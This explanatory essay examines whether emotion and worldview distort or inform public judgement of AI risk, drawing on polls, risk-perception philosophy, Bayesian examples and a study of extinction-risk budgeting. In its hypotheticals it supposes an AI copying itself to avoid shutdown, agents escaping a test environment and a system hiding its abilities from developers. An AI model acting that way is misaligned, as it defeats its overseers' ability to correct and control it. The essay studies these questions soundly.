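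How distant a danger feels may also affect how much it concerns people. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans in which 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, but only 35% about its effects on their own lives. While 43% were more concerned for society than for themselves, only 2.4% were more concerned for themselves. In an experiment testing whether bringing the danger closer increases concern, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. Stories with an identifiable victim raised concern more than stories with statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. The experiment did not measure whether people acted on their concern, and the personal stories that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested sometimes made a problem feel closer without changing what people wanted done.

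People also have little reason to act if they think nothing they do will help. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) reviewed experiments on frightening health messages and found that fear changed behaviour most when the message also convinced people that they could protect themselves. When it didn't, people were more likely to become defensive. The experiment with frightening and hopeful articles fits this, because people who thought regulation would be effective supported it more, but it didn't vary confidence in regulation separately from everything else. One voter also has almost no influence over how AI companies train their systems, whereas a smoker can give up cigarettes. In focus groups for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people worried about jobs rarely thought of political action, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

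Distrust could either encourage or discourage action. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, which is a good reason to demand regulation. But people who distrust these leaders may also dismiss their warnings. In the Politico poll, 26% thought the leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. None of these message experiments tested the effect of trust. A simple test would be to attribute the same warning to an AI executive for half the readers and to an independent scientist for the rest, then offer everyone a real petition to sign.

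Finally, many people find AI useful. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025, although 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 85% of chatbot users found chatbots helpful. Gallup found in 2025 that 64% of Americans planned to resist using AI in their own lives for as long as possible, so some of them have probably started using it since, or were already using it.

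It is less clear that finding AI useful makes people calmer. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, weekly users were much more positive about AI's effect on society, with 51% expecting a good effect and 27% a bad one. Chapman also found that heavy users worried less. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, and the chatbot experiment by Schmidt and colleagues found no change in general attitudes. Using a chatbot also doesn't show that someone's fear of extinction is insincere, because by giving it up they would lose a useful tool and do almost nothing to reduce the risk.

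## Whether feeling and worldview distort risk judgement or inform it

Polls can measure how many people fear AI, but not whether that fear is justified. Some writers on risk treat public fear as an error that experts should correct, while others think fear helps people notice things that experts miss. They developed these positions mostly by arguing about nuclear power, pollution and guns, but the same arguments apply to AI.

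### Jonas on fear as a guide to what matters

The philosopher Hans Jonas published *The Imperative of Responsibility* in German in 1979. He thought technology had given people the power to do worldwide, irreversible damage. In his view, the first duty is to make sure humanity survives, because without people nobody could be responsible for anything.

Jonas also asked how people could recognise what they might lose to a new technology before it was too late. His answer was the "heuristics of fear", a way of finding out what one values by imagining its loss. He argued that people know what they don't want much sooner than what they want, so moral philosophy "must consult our fears prior to our wishes" (quoted in Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015, *The Heuristics of Fear*).

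An emotional reaction to an imagined AI future can show people what they value, though not how likely that future is. Many people have never asked themselves whether it matters that humans decide who goes to prison. If they imagine machines making all such decisions competently, some will still recoil, and so learn that it matters to them.

Jonas called fear an "extremely useful first word" in ethics but not the last. He also wanted people to give bad predictions priority over good ones when humanity's survival is at stake. This rule is harder to defend, because there may be bad predictions on both sides. Halting AI might prevent extinction by AI, but it might also leave humanity without the tools to stop an engineered pandemic. Choosing between these risks requires comparing their probabilities, which people can't do by fear alone.

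Critics have also accused Jonas of favouring ecological tyranny, because he discussed suspending democracy to save humanity. Franzini Tibaldeo thinks he raised the possibility only as something to avoid. A similar problem arises with AI, since someone who puts survival above everything might accept a government that monitors every large computer.

Jonas thought it unjust to mock alarmists when things turn out well, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*). That is fair when people acted on the warning, as they did with the ozone layer, but the absence of a disaster doesn't by itself show that the warning helped.

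### Sunstein on neglected probabilities

The American law professor Cass Sunstein is much more suspicious of fear. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that when a risk arouses strong emotion, people focus on how bad the outcome would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is.

One of his main examples is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001), which *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* also describes. People said how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. For the penalty, the typical answer was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at a 99% chance. For the shock, it was $7 and $10, so making the shock 99 times as likely raised the typical answer by less than half.

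*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, by Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, reports a similar result for arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the resulting cancer vividly, people would pay about as much to remove a risk as to remove one ten times larger.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein concluded that governments should not simply follow public fears. He wanted experts, protected from political pressure, to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. Their analysis could call for more concern than the public feels, because people also neglect serious risks, as Sunstein says in *Misfearing* (2006). A person who treats a 5% chance of catastrophe as zero because chatbots seem friendly is also neglecting probability.

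Emotion may not fully explain these results. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov (2010) argued that people attend less to probability whenever the outcome isn't money, because an outcome such as a shock is hard to multiply by 1%. A reasonable view about AI can also easily look like probability neglect. Someone who wants strict regulation whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10% may have noticed the difference and decided that 1% is already far too high.

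Expert disagreement is a bigger problem for Sunstein's remedy, cost-benefit analysis, when the risk is AI. Experts can estimate how many cancers a given amount of arsenic will cause, but their estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction run from about zero to almost 100%. The result of the analysis would depend mostly on which experts the government chose.

### Kahan's reply that feelings express values

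In *Fear of Democracy*, a review of Sunstein's book, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argued that many of the fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's views of what makes a good society. Experts may know more about how many people a hazard kills, but Kahan (2005) argued in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* that they have no special competence to say what kind of society the law should favour. He added that experts' disagreements about risk also follow cultural lines.

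Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* cites a survey in which 87% of people who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection even if gun control greatly reduced crime. Better crime statistics would not change these people's minds about the law, because their objection doesn't depend on whether gun control reduces crime.

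Kahan also reinterprets the effect of vivid news. After a school shooting, egalitarians picture the dead children and come to see guns as more dangerous. Individualists picture staff who couldn't shoot back because the law kept their guns out of the school, and come to see gun control as more dangerous. The story is equally vivid for both groups, so vividness can't explain why they reach opposite conclusions.

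Kahan and Sunstein also make different predictions about what happens when people learn more. If feeling substitutes for missing information, it should influence better-informed people less. If people need information to see how a technology bears on their values, feeling should matter more as they learn. Kahan reports that his nanotechnology research supported the second prediction.

Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* that cultural cognition is a result of people's limited ability to process information, not an alternative to it. Many people pick up their beliefs about danger from those around them, and whole groups can be wrong in this way.

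The strongest objection to Kahan is that values can't settle factual questions. A person who dislikes big companies may have good reasons to want them restrained, but disliking them is no reason to think their reactors leak. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a genuine commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing the public's perceptions of risk. That is a good argument for listening to people's values, but a government can do so without accepting every factual belief that goes with them.

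Kahan worried that a law expressing one group's view of society may be unjust to everyone else, and he wondered whether the dull language of costs and benefits might help reduce conflict between groups. He said he was "very uncertain and ambivalent" about this.

Applied to AI, his argument explains why a lower p(doom) would not reassure everyone. Even if AI were certain to stay under human control, egalitarians would still object to a few companies owning it, and individualists would still object to the government controlling it. But an egalitarian who says AI will probably escape control because its owners are greedy is making a prediction, which needs evidence.

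### Roeser on unfairness and consent

Sabine Roeser, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks people can use emotions to recognise moral features of a risk that a calculation leaves out. In *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, she says sympathy can alert people to an unfair distribution of risks and benefits, and indignation to a risk imposed without consent. She also says enthusiasm for a technology may point to real benefits.

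In *Ethical Intuitions about Risks*, Roeser accepts that intuition is a bad guide to the size of a risk, but argues that it is a legitimate, and perhaps unavoidable, way to judge whether the risk is morally acceptable. In slides from 2019, she recommends using statistics to avoid what Sunstein calls probability neglect, and moral emotions to avoid "complexity neglect", her term for leaving out things like fairness and autonomy.

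Roeser also warns officials against ignoring public emotion and relying only on expert calculations, and against giving in to it without discussion, as she thinks Germany did when it turned against nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident. She would rather ask people why they feel as they do and then debate those reasons.

Another philosopher, Madeleine Hayenhjelm, objected that Roeser offers no standard for telling when an emotion is right. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, Roeser (2020) replied that emotion, observation and logic are all fallible, and that each needs its own kind of check. People check facts by looking, arguments by reasoning, and moral feelings by reflecting on them and listening to others.

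This reply is only partly convincing, because a whole society can share a prejudice. Roeser suggests that disgust may point to the unclear moral status of clones, but many people have also felt disgust at homosexuality, and hearing others agree made them more confident. It seems safer to treat a moral emotion as a reason to look for a problem. Someone indignant about AI can object that companies are risking everyone's lives, that most people never agreed to it, and that nobody can opt out. Someone disgusted by a humanoid robot may find no comparable objection.

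Roeser has applied her view to AI. She thinks people should pay attention to their emotions when discussing which tasks to give to machines and which to keep for humans.

### How likely, how bad, and who may decide

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "risk" for several questions at once. Feeling is more useful for some of them than for others:

| Question | What would help to answer it | What feeling can add |
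|---|---|---|
| How likely is the harm? | Evidence about AI systems and the people who build them | Usually little |
| How bad would it be? | Facts about the outcome, and what people value | A sense of what people would miss |
| Who may impose the risk? | Facts about who decides, who gains and who could be hurt, and a view of what is fair | An early sign of unfairness or missing consent |

Whether an AI system will try to gain power doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it, but how bad or unfair the result would be depends partly on what people care about. People often find out what they care about through their feelings.

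Feeling can help people judge how likely a risk is if experience has trained it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy when a situation has regular patterns and the expert has had plenty of practice with feedback. An experienced firefighter may sense that a floor is about to collapse. A programmer who has spent a year correcting AI-written code may have a good feeling for where the mistakes will be, but nobody has had that kind of practice with human extinction.

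Even people's first reactions to how bad extinction would be can be unstable. Most people in the surveys by Schubert and colleagues did not find extinction uniquely bad, but Future of Life Institute's *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) notes that small changes in the question made more people think about the long-term future. When the question said that this future would be extremely long and good, most respondents made it their main consideration.

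The case that feeling informs risk judgement is probably strongest on the question of who may impose a risk. Suppose a company plans an experiment that will earn it a billion dollars but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in a town. Residents who know the exact odds can still be furious without being mistaken. The same reasoning can support AI. A patient whose disease AI might cure can reasonably be angry if other people decide to halt the research without considering her.

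Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" if its object is the way the emotion makes it seem. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, and anger is fitting if somebody has done wrong. A fitting emotion may still be unhelpful, as when a justified fear keeps someone awake every night. Calm can also be unfitting. A person who sincerely puts the chance of extinction at 30% and feels nothing may have a correct estimate but an unfitting reaction.

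However, people can't show that AI is dangerous by saying that their fear of it is fitting, since they would first have to know how dangerous AI is to judge whether the fear is fitting.

### "You believe that only because you are anxious"

People often try to win an argument about AI by explaining their opponent's belief, for example by attributing alarm to anxiety, or calm to a cheerful nature, a job in the industry or a political party. Treating such an explanation as proof that the belief is false is the genetic fallacy, where "genetic" refers to the belief's origin.

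The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are poor evidence about molecules, but experiments have since confirmed the structure. Similarly, anxiety may lead someone to read about AI and find a good argument, which is as strong as it would be if a relaxed person had made it.

The origin of a belief matters when nothing else supports the belief and the same cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. Discovering such an origin removes a reason for holding the belief but gives no reason to believe the opposite. A thermometer stuck at 39°C shows a fever in everyone, so its reading doesn't indicate whether a patient is ill.

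Most people aren't stuck as completely as the thermometer. Suppose we knew how often an anxious and a relaxed person would become alarmed about a new technology (all these figures are invented):

| | Alarmed if the danger is real | Alarmed if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 90% | 60% |
| Relaxed person | 40% | 10% |

The anxious person's alarm is weak evidence of danger, because it is only 1.5 times likelier when the danger is real (90% against 60%). The relaxed person's alarm is stronger evidence, because it is four times likelier when the danger is real (40% against 10%). The anxious person stays calm 10% of the time when the danger is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, so their calm is fairly good evidence of safety. The relaxed person's calm (60% against 90%) is weak evidence. If we can't check the technical arguments, we should therefore pay most attention to people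 whose conclusions go against their temperament or interests.

The same test works for other influences. We can ask whether a conservative who is relaxed about AI would still be relaxed if a Democratic president were promoting it, whether an engineer would still think AI safe after moving to another industry, or whether someone alarmed about AI would still be alarmed if none of their friends were. If the answer is no, the belief needs some other support. An outsider can seldom be sure of the answer, which is a good reason to use the test mainly on oneself.

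### How two people can reason correctly and still disagree

Suppose Ana starts with a 1% estimate, or prior, that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and Ben starts with 20%. They then both learn that, in a well-run test, an AI system copied itself to avoid being shut down. Both think this result was three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that the danger is real compared with the chance that it isn't:

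new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio here is 3. Ana's odds go from 1:99 to 3:99, and Ben's go from 1:4 to 3:4. The table also shows what would happen with other ratios:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 20% |
| After the test result, with a ratio of 3 | 3% | 43% |
| The same result, with a ratio of 9 | 8% | 69% |
| The same result, with a ratio of 1 | 1% | 20% |
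| After five independent results, each with a ratio of 3 | 71% | 98% |

With a ratio of 3, both have reasoned correctly. They started 19 percentage points apart and are now 40 points apart, even though they agree completely about what the new evidence means. Nothing in the example suggests that either of them is biased, though someone watching them argue might think so.

Now suppose Ben reads about the test on a day when he is anxious about his health. Everything feels ominous, so he treats the result as nine times as likely if the danger is real than if it is not, and ends up at 69% instead of 43%. His health has no bearing on what the test shows, so he is making the ordinary error of taking an incidental mood as information. If Ana is cheerful and shrugs off the result, treating it as equally likely whether or not the danger is real, she makes the same kind of mistake in the other direction.

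Enough independent results would bring them much closer, as the last row shows, but five news stories about the same test count as one result.

### Can temperament justify a prior?

Ana and Ben disagree only because their priors differ. Ana may compare AI to earlier technologies, while Ben may compare it to a new species, and neither comparison is obviously wrong.

Temperament may have influenced their choices. A nervous person might find the comparison with species more natural and then feel that it was the only sensible one. Temperament can explain why someone holds a prior without justifying it, because being nervous is not evidence about AI. A justification has to be a reason that someone with a different temperament could also recognise.

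Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Some think that a given body of evidence supports exactly one estimate, in which case at least one of Ana and Ben has the wrong prior. Others think that several priors can be reasonable. On that view, temperament might lead them to different reasonable priors, but it wouldn't make an unreasonable prior reasonable.

One defence of anxiety is that it evolved to protect people. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2001) compared it to a smoke detector, which should be sensitive enough to give some false alarms because they are only a nuisance, while missing a real fire can be fatal. This justifies taking precautions against unlikely dangers, but anxiety is not a good reason for thinking those dangers are likely, because such a sensitive detector often goes off when there is no fire.

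Suppose Ben realises he would have started at 1% if he had been born calmer. He shouldn't just switch to 1%, because Ana could equally realise that she would have started at 20% if she had been born more anxious. But both now have a reason to be less sure of their numbers. They could each ask which decisions make sense at both 3% and 43%. Independent safety tests for powerful AI systems probably do, but a complete halt to AI research might not, so the difference between their estimates matters for that decision.

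### Mistakes that don't need emotion

People can also misjudge existential risks for reasons that seem to have little to do with fear or ideology. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that protects humanity. Participants had $100 million to divide among three independent dangers, with the aim of minimising the chance that any of the three disasters would happen. They were told how likely each disaster was and how much the money could reduce that likelihood.

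The problem is unusual because humanity has to survive every danger, so its overall chance of survival is the chance of surviving each one, multiplied together. A simpler example with two dangers shows why this matters. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving one and an 80% chance of surviving the other, and spending the whole budget on either would raise that chance by ten percentage points:

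| How to spend the budget | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Nothing on either | 0.50 × 0.80 = 40% |
| All on the safer danger | 0.50 × 0.90 = 45% |
| Half on each | 0.55 × 0.85 = 46.75% |
| All on the worse danger | 0.60 × 0.80 = 48% |

The best choice is to spend all the money on the worse danger, though many people would divide it. An extra point of survival there is worth more, because it is multiplied by 80% instead of 50%.

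Elga and colleagues proved that the best way to divide the money depends on one number for each danger, the current chance of survival divided by how much the money could raise that chance. Dangers with lower numbers should get more money. The researchers then compared people's choices with the best divisions across 120 versions of the problem.

People spread the money too evenly across the three dangers. The researchers measured evenness with entropy, which ranges from 0 when one danger gets all the money to about 1.10 when all three get equal shares. The best divisions averaged 0.83, while people's averaged 1.03. People gave more to dangers that money could reduce a lot, but too little to dangers that humanity was unlikely to survive.

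The first experiment had 783 participants. In the second, 797 people saw the same problems described as chances of survival instead of disaster. Another 492 were also told how many times larger each chance of survival would become if they spent the whole budget on it, which nearly gave them the key number. Neither change helped. The researchers had recruited about 3,600 people and excluded those who did not finish or failed a comprehension check, so the 2,072 who remained were the more careful ones.

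Nothing in the task was frightening. The dangers were abstract, the descriptions were mostly numbers, and people could take their time. Elga and colleagues did not measure emotion, so they can't rule out that it played some part, but difficulty with multiplication explains the results well enough. Removing all feeling from decisions about AI would therefore not make them correct.

Spreading money evenly can be more sensible in real life than it was in this experiment, because the first million spent on a danger often achieves more than the last, and nobody knows the true chances of survival. The participants were also members of the public, and people who make such decisions professionally might do better. But people probably can't rely on intuition for these decisions. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk, so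 that they don't have to combine the numbers themselves.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* found that players in a game did not divide their spending well when they could pay to reduce the chance of "extinction". They played up to 100 rounds with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of extinction, which cost them their whole bonus and ended their earnings.

### Checking one's own judgement

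A father who reads that AI agents have left a test environment might feel sick with worry, while an investor who reads the same news might not feel much. Both can check in a few ways whether their reactions are informing their judgement or distorting it.

They can start by asking where the feeling came from. The father may have slept badly or just read an unrelated story about a kidnapping. The investor may have had a good week on the stock market. If the feeling has nothing to do with AI, they should wait a day and read the report again. If it does come from AI, they should try to say what it is about. The father may find that he is less worried about extinction than about his daughter's future job.

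They can also imagine the opposite result. The investor could ask whether he would have called the test unrealistic if the agents had stayed where they were. The father could ask whether that result would have reassured him. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) tested this method with students who had strong views on the death penalty. Asking the students how they would have judged a study with the opposite result made them more even-handed, while telling them to be fair and unbiased did much less.

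It helps to write down in advance what would change one's mind, and by how much. The father might decide that two years of tests in which advanced systems never resisted control would halve his estimate. The investor might decide that a system hiding its abilities from its developers would double his. If either can't think of any result that would change his estimate, it probably doesn't rest on evidence. If the result arrives and he finds a reason to ignore it, he can at least check that reason against what he wrote.

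Finally, they can judge separately how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and who has the right to risk it. The father may find he thinks extinction is only 2% likely but that no company should be allowed to take that chance. The investor may put it at 10% and think the possible cures justify the risk. More evidence about AI could bring their estimates together, but they would still have to argue about whether anyone may take the risk.
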